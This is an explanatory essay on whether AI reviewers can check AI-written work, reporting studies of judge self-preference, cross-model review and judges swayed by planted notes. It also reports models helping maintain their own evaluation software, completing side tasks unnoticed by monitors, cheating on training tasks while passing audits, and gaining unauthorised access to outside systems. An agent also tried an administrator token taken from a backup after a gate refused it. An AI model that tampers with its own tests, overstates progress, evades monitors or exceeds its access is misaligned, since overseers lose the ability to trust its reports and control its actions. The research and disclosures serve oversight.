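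Both figures can be true of one model because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose two models disagree on 1,000 problems, and the stronger one is right on 950 of them. If it votes for itself on 900 of those 950 and on 43 of the other 50, about 95% of its votes for itself are correct, but it has also voted for itself on 86% of the problems it got wrong. The 86% matters more for the payment fix, because the reviewer has a mistake to catch only when the worker is wrong.

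### Equally wrong answers

Even the 86% figure doesn't prove favouritism, because a model that fails a problem probably also has trouble judging answers to it. It might have accepted someone else's mistake just as easily.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating four earlier experiments with a control. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to the same rival, and recorded the probability again. The difference is the part of the preference that depends on whose answer it is:

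self-preference = chance of voting for its own worse answer − chance of voting for another model's worse answer

On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54%. In the control, it voted for other models' wrong answers with an average probability of about 34%, which is 20 percentage points lower. This comparison uses only 20 wrong answers, because the model made few mistakes. The 54% is not comparable with the 86% reported by Chen and colleagues, who counted final verdicts.

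The control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4%. The detailed results give the same average across the 50 combinations of judge and dataset outside news summaries, and the paper's conclusion also gives the remainder as 10.4%. The abstract can be misread as saying that the results that stayed statistically significant covered 89.6% of the bias. Of all 54 combinations, 28 still showed statistically significant self-preference after the control.

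The average understates the remaining bias and hides how much it varies. Some judges were harsher on their own wrong answers than on other models', so their reductions exceeded 100% and pulled the average up. Counting those reductions as 100% would lower the average to about 85%. Larger models tended to keep more of the bias. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B went from 65% to 23 points, while the small Llama 3.2 3B ended up 13 points harsher on itself. On the news summaries that started the debate, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models'. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so that reversal depends on its judgement.

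The replacement answers might have been wrong in more obvious ways than the judge's own, so Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent but had more statistical noise. They also retested a remedy that Chen and colleagues had recommended, making the judge write out its reasoning before it votes. With the control in place, reasoning helped some judges, but the Qwen models seemed to favour themselves more.

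The control explains the bad votes, but a judge that picks a wrong answer because the problem is too hard can still do harm. If the Qwen figures applied to the shop's reviewer, using an equally capable but unrelated model might reduce the chance of backing the worker's mistake from 54% to roughly 34%. To reduce it much further, the shop would need a reviewer that is better at solving the problem.

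### One's own beliefs and one's own prose

In most of these experiments, a judge chose between two answers, whereas the reviewer of the payment fix sees one change and decides whether it is good enough. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied a more similar task in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their judges received one piece of work and a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a text contained no commas or whether a program would pass a particular test. Software determined the correct answers. For each judge, the researchers divided the rate at which it passed its own failures by the rate at which it passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

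On programming problems, eight of the 12 judges had a ratio reliably above 1. It was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so its ratio is probably large because it passed very few failures by other models, and the ratio divides by that rate. On a test of following simple instructions, only two of the 12 had a ratio reliably above 1. The bias was also much weaker than when the same judges compared two answers side by side.

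Pombal and colleagues report that the bias remains when they control for task difficulty and judge quality. Part of the ratio may still come from shared errors, such as misreading a problem the same way twice, rather than from a preference for familiar work.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, October 2026) provides the best evidence against the idea that models prefer their own writing. It reanalyses a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models then chose between each description and one written by a person. Some models write more attractive text than others, and some choose model-written text more readily, so Żatuchin adjusted for both tendencies and measured how much preference remained when a model judged its own writing.

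That own-model premium was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study would usually have detected a premium of about 3.4 points or more, so a smaller one could exist. The models' shared preference for GPT-4's text was much stronger than any preference for their own. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time. These are old models, and none had to choose directly between its own text and another model's. But if the pattern holds for code, a model from another company may favour a tidy-looking fix as much as a copy of the worker would.

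Żatuchin also applied the calculation to a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues and found a much larger own-model effect. In that experiment, models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. A passage that a model writes from memory contains the answer it would already give, so a preference for its own text can't be separated from agreement with what the text says. In Laurito's experiment, the human and the model described the same item from the same facts, so such agreement had little influence on the choice.

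This would explain why the results conflict. A copy of a model tends to favour that model's answer when the task depends on what the model believes, but shows little favouritism when only the writing differs. If so, the danger for the payment fix is a false belief that the worker and the reviewer share, which rewriting the code in another style would not correct.

### Telling the reviewer who did the work

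A reviewer may also react to being told whose work it is judging. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each pick 20 story elements from a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, without writing anything themselves. All ten models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale.

Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average marks than other models'. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was. That analysis left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks, but another analysis with all ten also found no significant self-preference.

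Chae and colleagues then told the judges that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". The judges gave an average of about 4.9 to selections labelled as their own and about 4.5 to those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges showed this difference. The difference is somewhat larger, relative to the scale, than the effect of stated authorship in Khullar and colleagues' tests on insecure code, perhaps because judging a story idea leaves more room for opinion.

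Anthropic runs a similar test on its own models because it uses Claude to review transcripts of Claude's behaviour. In the test described in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, published in April 2026, models scored how safely an agent had behaved on a ten-point scale. Some of the agents had done something unacceptable, such as expanding their own permissions. The prompt attributed each transcript either to Claude or to another company's model. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more lenient towards transcripts attributed to Claude, by less than 0.2 points. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the difference was less than 0.1 points and indistinguishable from zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favouritism, especially when the instructions included a reminder that it was Claude.

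These results are reassuring only about labels. A small Claude model that was not among the graders wrote all the transcripts, and Anthropic chose it so that the graders could not recognise their own work. The test therefore can't show whether a Claude reviewer catches the mistakes a Claude worker tends to make. The shop can avoid the label problem more easily by not telling the reviewer who wrote the payment fix.

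### A new session with the same model

The case for a fresh context would be stronger if reviewers with one also found more faults. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. For example, one error made a program that counted business days treat Saturday as a working day.

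Claude then reviewed each piece in four ways: once in the session that produced it, twice in that session with the first review still visible, in a new session given only the work, and in a new session given the work and the original request. Song ran each arrangement three times on every piece and scored the reviews by F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a review's findings that match a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors that the review finds), so it is low if either rate is low.

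| Arrangement | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, work and request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, two reviews | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Review in a new session did significantly better than repeated review in the old one (p = 0.004), but its lead over a single review in the old session could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The single review found slightly more of the planted errors but raised more false alarms. Repeating the review in the same session seems to have added noise. A second review is therefore better done in a new session, but the experiment does not show that reviewing in a new session is better than reviewing once in the old one.

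The first version of the paper made the stronger claim that the new session beat all three alternatives and kept its lead in every run. Song later withdrew this claim because the new session came first only in the first run, with an F1 of 37.2%, and then fell to 25.0% and 23.7%. Song also found that one run of the single same-session review was unreliable. Its reviews existed only as summaries that another Claude session had written into files, without the raw output, and 92% of the run's findings appeared word for word in the script that created those files. The new session's lead over a single review is statistically significant only if that run is included.

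Song also notes that many of the new-session reviews came out in English, although the work and the answer key were in Korean. Part of the scoring compared keywords with the Korean answer key, so it may have missed correct findings in English. But Claude may reason better in English, so it is unclear whether the switch raised or lowered the scores. The scoring could also give credit for a finding that identified the right line but described the wrong problem, and it counted reports of real faults that nobody had planted as false alarms.

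The small advantage of the new session seems hard to reconcile with Khullar and colleagues' results, where a fresh context made ratings much more accurate. One possible reason is that Claude had planted the errors in separate sessions, so they weren't mistakes it had made while doing the job and might have defended. The tasks also differ, and a new session can make a lenient reviewer stricter without helping it report faults it doesn't know how to find.

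In Song's experiment, the best-scoring arrangement gave the reviewer only the work. That suits errors like the misplaced Saturday, but a reviewer checking the payment fix this way would not see the manager's condition about deliberate repeat purchases. Giving the reviewer the request lowered the score, but the difference was not quite significant, and most of the planted errors seem to have been visible without the request. Withholding the manager's request on this evidence would be unwise.

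### A reviewer from another company

In October 2026, Song extended the experiment with three outside reviewers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. As single reviewers, they offered no clear gain. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, 32.3%, but this was not significantly better than Claude's 28.6% in a new session. Gemini Flash scored 24.0% with the request and 27.0% without it, no better than Claude reviewing its own work once in the original session.

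The advantage appeared when two reviewers worked on the same piece. In the first run, Claude in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of these, so together they caught 85 (56.7%). Two new-session reviews by Claude together caught 64 (42.7%), which was significantly fewer (p = 0.006).

The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using a different model. In Song's comparison on the 29 pieces with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude had written every piece, so the experiment also couldn't show whether Claude would be equally useful reviewing GPT-5.4's work.

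The 56.7% is the highest result from several combinations of runs. Across all of them, mixed pairs found between 45% and 57% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30% and 43%. Even in the best mixed pair, the two models missed many of the same errors. Together they caught 85, but they would have caught about 96 if their chances of finding an error had been independent.

The better choice of reviewer may also depend on the kind of work. On the tutorials, all six arrangements with an outside reviewer scored higher than all four with Claude as the reviewer. On the programs, Claude in a new session scored highest, at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these differences for significance, and ten pieces of each kind are too few to settle the question. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an outside reviewer is always better for code.

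Outside reviewers also raised some false alarms that a copy of the worker would be less likely to raise. By Song's rough keyword count, 9.4% of their false alarms came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most of these claimed that a feature or tool specific to Claude didn't exist. In the shop, a reviewer that didn't know about a recent feature of the payment provider might reject a correct fix for using it, so the worker would need a way to answer the objection.

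### When the reviewer writes the final version

In Song's experiments, the reviewers could only list faults. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the reviewer produced the final version. One model wrote a program to solve a competitive programming problem. A reviewer then read the problem and the program, and either returned the draft unchanged or rewrote it. It could not run the code. Hidden tests checked whether the draft and the final version worked.

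They tried Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in every combination on 116 problems of medium or high difficulty, giving both models the same instructions. A fix means the draft failed and the final version passed, and a regression means the reverse.

| Writer | Reviewer | Drafts that passed | Fixes | Regressions | Final versions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 (71.6%) | 26 | 5 | 104 (89.7%) |
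| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 (71.6%) | 21 | 6 | 98 (84.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | 106 (91.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 13 | 96 (82.8%) |

Claude's review rescued most of GPT-5.5's failed drafts, while GPT-5.5's review of Claude did more harm than good. Part of the reason is arithmetic, since a good writer leaves a reviewer little to fix and a lot to break:

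change in pass rate = (share of drafts that fail × chance of a fix) − (share that pass × chance of a regression)

When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, 28.4% of them failed. Claude fixed 79% of those, a gain of 22.4 percentage points, and broke 6% of the working drafts, a loss of 4.3 points, so the pass rate rose by 18.1 points. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, only 8.6% failed. GPT-5.5 fixed 30% of those, a gain of 2.6 points, but broke 12% of the working drafts, a loss of 11.2 points, so the pass rate fell by 8.6 points. At those rates, GPT-5.5 would have improved the results only if more than about 29% of the drafts it received had been wrong.

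The reviewer here has taken over the worker's job, much like the reviewer that edited the payment code and approved its own change. Any program it rewrites goes to submission unchecked, and the writer has no chance to defend a draft that worked. Using separate models and a fresh context does not prevent this.

A perfect check that compared each draft with the rewritten version and kept whichever one worked would have produced 109 successes in either order. With GPT-5.5 writing and Claude reviewing, these would have been 83 good drafts and 26 fixes. With Claude writing and GPT-5.5 reviewing, they would have been 106 good drafts and three fixes. The actual totals were 104 and 96, and the whole gap between them comes from working programs that the reviewers broke. Even an imperfect check that caught only some of these regressions would have narrowed the gap.

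In one of the regressions, GPT-5.5 received a working program from Claude that kept numbers in a sorted list, and replaced its method with one that failed. After reading a selection of cases, Xiang and colleagues thought that helpful reviews usually repaired one detail, while harmful ones discarded the writer's approach and started again, though they did not count how often each happened. A reviewer that starts again is no longer reviewing, because it is solving the problem from its own understanding and using the draft only as a suggestion.

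The experiment is small. After Xiang and colleagues corrected for making many comparisons, the drop when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude was barely statistically significant, and the direct comparison between the two orders was not significant. At least one of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test software from reading GPT-5.5's program, so GPT-5.5's drafts may have been somewhat better than their score suggests. Claude was also the stronger programmer, so the effect of using a different model can't be separated from the effect of using a better one. GPT-5.5's gains from reviewing its own drafts show that a second attempt can help even without a different model.

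No combination beat Claude working alone, which passed 106 problems. This is evidence against letting a weaker reviewer replace a stronger worker's code after only reading it. It isn't enough reason for a shop with one clearly stronger model to let that model write the payment fix and skip the review. The reviewers couldn't run the program, and the problems were self-contained puzzles with complete instructions, so no reviewer had a chance to catch code that did what the coordinator meant but not what the manager asked for.

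Xiang and colleagues suggest telling the reviewer to decide first whether to change anything, and to keep the writer's structure when in doubt. That might have saved some of the 13 programs that GPT-5.5 broke. But the reviewer alone would still judge whether its rewrite was an improvement.

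## Who supplies the evidence and who controls the test

The shop could send the payment fix to a reviewer from another company, with a fresh context, and still not get an independent check. A reviewer that reads only the worker's report and code depends on the worker for its evidence. If the worker also wrote or repaired the tests, the reviewer depends on the worker for the test results too.

### Simulated visitors to a sign-up page

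In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only what its evaluator could see. The agent edited a website's sign-up pages to get more visitors to register. In each round, it changed the pages and explained why, and an evaluator accepted or rejected the change. Accepted changes went live, and the software undid rejected ones. Each of three evaluators handled three runs of six rounds, for a total of 54 rounds.

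A separate program simulated the visitors. It measured four features of the pages: whether they had a clear prompt to sign up, how large they were, how many steps registration took and how long the text was. It used these to calculate how many of a fixed group of visitors would register. The program ran on a network with no connection to the agent's. To confirm this, Park and Choi placed a secret code on that network and checked at the start of every run that the agent could not fetch it.

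The first evaluator accepted any change for which the agent had edited files and given a reason. The second was a stronger model that read the complete pages, the edits, the agent's summary and its own earlier verdicts. It was instructed to reject changes by default and warned that decorative additions can put visitors off. The third evaluator accepted a change only if simulated registrations rose.

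The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds. In 56% of them, registrations stayed the same or fell.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted per run of six | Accepted changes that did not help | Highest registrations | Final registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's word | 6.0 | 56% | 95 | 77 |
| Stronger model reading the files | 3.0 | 44% | 100 | 87 |
| Simulated registrations | 2.7 | 0% | 113 | 113 |

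The pages started with about 33 registrations, and every arrangement did well at first because the original pages had obvious faults. In one run that relied on the agent's word, registrations rose from 33 to 104 in three rounds as the agent removed unnecessary steps and wrote a clearer headline. Registrations then slipped to 91 after it added a testimonial and other standard marketing elements, but the agent reported all six changes as improvements.

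The stronger model was more careful, but the published rates imply that in its 18 rounds it accepted four of ten unhelpful changes and rejected three of eight helpful ones. With so few rounds, it may have been doing no better than chance.

In one round, the model accepted a restyled heading and a list of benefits because they seemed to make the page easier to use. Registrations fell by 23 because the page was too large. The model rejected two rewrites because it thought they had broken some links, although they would have added 15 and 16 registrations. Its reasons were plausible, but the files contained no information about how visitors would react.

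At least one of the model's supposed mistakes was arguably good judgement. The agent had removed the email verification step for new users, and the model objected that this would only add unverified accounts. The simulator counted seven more registrations and no loss. Outside evidence can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Likewise, a count of double charges would not show that the coordinating agent's version of the payment fix rejected genuine repeat orders.

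### When the answer is visible in the work

Park and Choi repeated the experiment with a task that an evaluator could check by reading the pages. The pages had to meet five requirements, including an email field, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. This time, the stronger model accepted no unhelpful changes. When the evaluator relied on the agent's account, half of the changes it accepted were unhelpful.

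The two tasks differed in difficulty as well as in where the evidence was. On the second task, the unhelpful changes were harmless polishing of pages that already met the requirements, and the model only had to count requirements to reject them. Predicting how visitors will respond to a testimonial is harder. Still, the result fits the reasonable view that a reviewer doesn't need outside evidence when the work itself contains the answer. A reviewer of the payment fix can see from the code that the software remembers each order for one minute, but it needs the payment provider's records to find out how late a repeated request can arrive.

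Park and Choi present their study as a pilot, and some of its figures are true by definition. An evaluator that accepts only changes that raise registrations can't accept an unhelpful one, so its 0% was guaranteed. The 56% for relying on the agent's word is the share of its changes that did not help. Nobody asked the agent for a considered verdict, so the figure does not measure self-attribution bias.

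The pilot used one agent model and one judge model, and three runs are too few to establish which arrangement ends with the most registrations. Park and Choi also wrote the formula that determined how simulated visitors behaved. If the formula had made testimonials attract visitors, the stronger model's decisions would have looked better. They defend the formula by citing research on real website experiments, some of which found that about two-thirds of the ideas experts thought plausible had no effect or did harm.

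Park and Choi also changed a definition after registering their plan. The plan counted an accepted change as a failure only if its effect was exactly zero, whereas the paper also counts changes that made things worse. Under the original definition, all three evaluators would have had a failure rate of zero on the first task, because every unhelpful change they accepted made things worse. The new definition makes more sense, and Park and Choi disclose the change and report both results. But changing the definition makes their main comparison exploratory rather than a test of a fixed prediction.

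The third evaluator had told the agent the registration figures as well as the verdict, and the figures might have helped it choose better changes. When Park and Choi withheld the figures and gave only the verdict, the final average was 110, close to the original 113. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from blocking bad changes, which strengthens their case.

### Judges that find the evidence and then defer

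A model with the right tools can also collect outside evidence itself. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), four models judged whether other agents had completed their tasks. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect the finished files, and were instructed to investigate before deciding. The five sets of tasks included fixing software, reorganising files and searching the web. Separate checks established which tasks the agents had really completed.

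Each judge assessed each piece of work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then had the judge repeat the process with one sentence added to its instructions, describing a made-up earlier review by a domain expert that contradicted the verdict. If the judge had passed the work, the fictional expert had confidently found some requirements unmet. If the judge had failed it, the expert had found that it met them all.

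Each judge assessed about 980 pieces of work. The middle column of results below shows the worst case, in which someone adds the note only when the judge is right. In the last column, the note contradicts every verdict, so it can also correct mistakes.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Note contradicts correct verdicts only | Note contradicts every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
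| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate when the note contradicted only its correct verdicts. It abandoned 287 of its 747 correct verdicts, or 38%. The paper's abstract mentions losses of up to 40%, but some individual results were worse. Qwen3-235B abandoned 36 of 47 correct verdicts on one set of database tasks. The note helped Sonnet 4.6 about as often as it hurt, correcting 81 wrong verdicts and reversing 78 correct ones.

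In most of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges investigated, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. Brown and colleagues classed 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's this way. In one database task, a judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had arrived but failed the work anyway, citing the expert. The smaller models more often cut the investigation short or invented a reason to change their verdict. A panel of three models made these classifications, with Opus 4.7 as a member and tie-breaker. Opus therefore helped to classify its own failures, though the researchers also compared the panel's work with human labels.

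When judges took more investigative steps, the Claude models reversed correct verdicts slightly more often, and the other two models did so less often. This is only a correlation, and difficult tasks may lead a judge both to take more steps and to change its verdict.

Deferring to an expert can be reasonable. The judges were wrong about a quarter of the time without the note, and they had no way to know that the expert didn't exist. An expert's contrary finding is a good reason to reconsider an uncertain impression of a difficult task, but a poor one when the judge has just counted the records and the expert has given no evidence. The experiment is therefore better evidence that judges weigh such notes badly than that they should ignore them.

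The wording of the note made a large difference. Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6, acting as the judge, a list of possible faults and measured how many more it reported after reading a note about them. When told that the faults were present, it reported roughly half of those it had not already found. Asking it only to check for them had less than half that effect. Assertions credited to an expert were about twice as effective as those credited to an earlier model judge. Across all four judges, even a remark from someone who had "only skimmed this quickly" overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts.

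A reviewer of the payment fix would probably receive notes like these, since the worker may report that the tests pass and the coordinating agent may add that the fix is sound. On four of the five sets of tasks, judges reversed more correct verdicts after notes that falsely reported failure than after notes that falsely reported success. The exception was the set closest to the payment fix, repairs to real software. There, after a false report of success, judges passed 36% of the bad repairs they had previously failed, and after a false report of failure, they failed 21% of the good repairs they had previously passed.

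The best simple remedy was one line in Sonnet 4.6's instructions, telling it to reach its own conclusion and not to defer to any earlier verdict. With that line, the share of correct verdicts that the note turned wrong fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts that it corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. The researchers knew what kind of note to expect when they wrote the line, so it may work less well against other misleading information.

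Park and Choi's third evaluator could not make this mistake because it compared two numbers and did not read any notes. A shop that wants the same protection would have to let an outside result, such as a failed test for double charges, block the release even if the reviewer is satisfied.

### A model that debugged its own tests

A blocking test helps only if the worker can't change what it measures. Suppose the shop's test for double charges crashes, and the worker repairs it before handing in the payment fix. If the worker wrongly believes that repeated requests always arrive within a minute, the repaired test may check only the first minute. A fix based on the same mistake will then pass, even though the worker acted in good faith.

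Anthropic disclosed a more important case in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. A system card describes a new model's abilities and the safety tests the company ran on it. Staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". Such infrastructure typically includes the software that gives the model its test tasks and records its scores.

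Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could influence the system built to measure its capabilities. The model might, for example, make a dangerous ability look weaker than it is. Anthropic also warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Even a well-intentioned model's changes can distort a score, since an accidental error in the test software can do as much damage as deliberate tampering.

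The possibility is not just theoretical: according to OpenAI, some of its own agents altered evaluation settings in July 2026.

Anthropic thought the risk with Opus 4.6 was small because it considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It said it was monitoring the problem and developing mitigations, but did not describe them in that passage.

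The scores may also have mattered less than usual for one of the main decisions, which was whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model had exceeded most of the test thresholds meant to rule this out, so any attempt to look weak on those tests mostly failed. Anthropic relied instead on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could do it.

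### Replies from critics

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that most of the system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. He also quoted Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, who praised Anthropic for publishing so much detail but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" and called for independent evaluators with real authority. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge and is also quoted in the post, did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous but worried that Anthropic was "marking their own homework" just as the tests were becoming more consequential.

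Anthropic's capability teams wrote a report, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed and criticised it before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safeguards the model needed. This does separate duties, but accountants would still see a self-review threat because everyone involved works for the same firm.

The most serious objection is that Anthropic's second reason is circular. If Claude could have tampered with its tests, the absence of bad results is weak evidence that it didn't.

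The objection is partly right. The disclosure is about capability tests, but the evidence about Claude's goals came from a separate alignment assessment. The argument is circular only to the extent that Claude could also have influenced that assessment. The assessment relied heavily on automated audits, but it also drew on tests by outside organisations, studies of the model's internal activity and reports from staff who had used the model. Tampering with the test software would not have changed what those staff noticed.

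Another finding in the system card makes the second reason less reliable. Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting the attention of automated monitors. The tests asked the model to do this, so they aren't evidence that it would do so unprompted. But finding nothing suspicious was less reassuring for Opus 4.6 than for a model that was worse at avoiding detection.

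Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the same model addresses tampering separately. It argues that Opus 4.6 was unable to undermine the alignment assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. If that is true, the argument is no longer circular, because even a model with bad goals could not have faked a clean result. But the claim that the model is unreliable is itself a judgement about its capabilities. That judgement is much more independent if it rests on the mistakes staff see every day than if it rests on test scores, because Claude helped to maintain the software that produced the scores.

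### An outside review and a missed incident

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of the risk report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It mainly disagreed about whether the alignment assessment would have detected a problem. The model might have behaved differently because it recognised the tests. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more.

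METR also said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Public use is outside evidence in Park and Choi's sense, because it does not come from test software that Claude helped to repair. It is better evidence about common failures than about rare ones or behaviour that a model might save for an unusual opportunity.

A more serious incident had already happened when the system card appeared in February 2026. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. One case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had not tried to hide what they did, so the incident is not evidence of secret goals. But it happened during a cybersecurity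 evaluation, and Anthropic did not discover it for more than six months.

Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts that it believed might involve internet access. To disclose the incidents quickly, it had an AI agent do the search. The search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic noticed only in August, while gathering material to share with METR. A human search might not have done better, since people can't read that many transcripts quickly. Still, preparing evidence for an outsider exposed a gap in the company's own search.

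### Later Claude models and other laboratories

By September 2026, Anthropic had become less confident about its models. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. METR's tests supported Anthropic's separate view that the risk from the models automating AI research was low.

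Claude models still had a large part in testing Claude. In the automated audit of Mythos 5.1, its predecessor, Mythos 5, both conducted and graded the conversations. Anthropic listed several weaknesses of the audit, including unrealistic scenarios and a lack of very long tasks, but not the use of one Claude model to examine another, although the two may well share blind spots. Mythos 5.1 was also somewhat generous when grading Claude models, which matters if Anthropic uses it to test the next one.

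Anthropic has some direct evidence that its automated assessment can miss a problem. It trained a version of Opus that learned to cheat on its training tasks, and that version still passed the assessment, with a slightly better overall score than before. Critics of the Opus 4.6 disclosure should want this kind of experiment, because the researchers knew there was a problem to find. A shop could run a similar test by planting a known fault in the payment software and checking whether the tests detect it.

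It is hard to tell how common the practice is at other companies. Mowshowitz says OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from the same month, but gives no details. He also considers the documents OpenAI and Google publish about their models far less detailed than Anthropic's. So a company may be using a model to repair its own tests without mentioning it. Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that punishing only the most open company would give the others a reason to stay silent.

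## Designs that keep the checker and the doer apart

The shop could tell its coordinating agent to leave the payment code alone, or it could have the release system reject the agent's approval of any code the agent has edited. Unlike the instruction, the release check works whatever the model does, as long as there is no other way to release the code. Most other designs fall between these two in how much they rely on the model's compliance.

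### Instructions

The easiest design is to add a line to the coordinator's instructions, such as the request to wait for teammates that Anthropic suggests. This can prevent takeovers that happen because the coordinator doesn't know where its job ends. But if the coordinator overlooks the line or treats a failing test as an exception, it can still edit the code.

Agents may not test their limits often. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares a written rules file with an enforced gate for four coding agents. With a neutral rules file and no gate, the agents crossed a forbidden boundary in only 4 of 60 runs. When there was a gate, it refused requests in 5 of 90 steps, all from OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. In one of those steps, the gate refused OpenCode seven times, and the agent reported that it had tried several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file.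 The results were inconclusive by the experiment's own criteria. If these figures are typical, most agents stay within bounds even without a gate, and a gate matters for the occasional one that keeps trying.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports a much worse result. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and a DeepSeek model permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations, despite instructions to get explicit approval first. But Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming the agent would grant its own request, so a model that asked first, as instructed, failed. This scoring is too harsh for an agent with an attentive user, but roughly accurate for a team whose software approves requests automatically, as Claude Code does with teammates' plans. When Jing repeated a case, a model's answers agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, even at the setting meant to minimise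 randomness.

### Fewer tools

A stricter design lets the supervisor read files, assign tasks and send messages, but removes its tools for editing files and running commands. Claude Code's former delegate mode worked this way. The supervisor then can't do the job itself even if it tries, unless it has another way to make the same change.

The most common one is a shell, which runs typed commands and can therefore also change files. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 attempted 45 tasks in Claude Code with the shell but without the file-editing tools. Its score was within one task of its scores in ordinary runs. Removing the editing tools from the shop's coordinator would therefore achieve little if it still had the shell.

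*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) checked whole products for such gaps. It listed 599 outcomes that matter for security, such as deleting a file outside the project, and worked out the smallest group of parties that could bring each one about. In OpenCode's planning mode, the main agent can't use the normal editing tools, but it could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in building mode without any other party. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has a planning mode that removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes there fell from 552 to 76.

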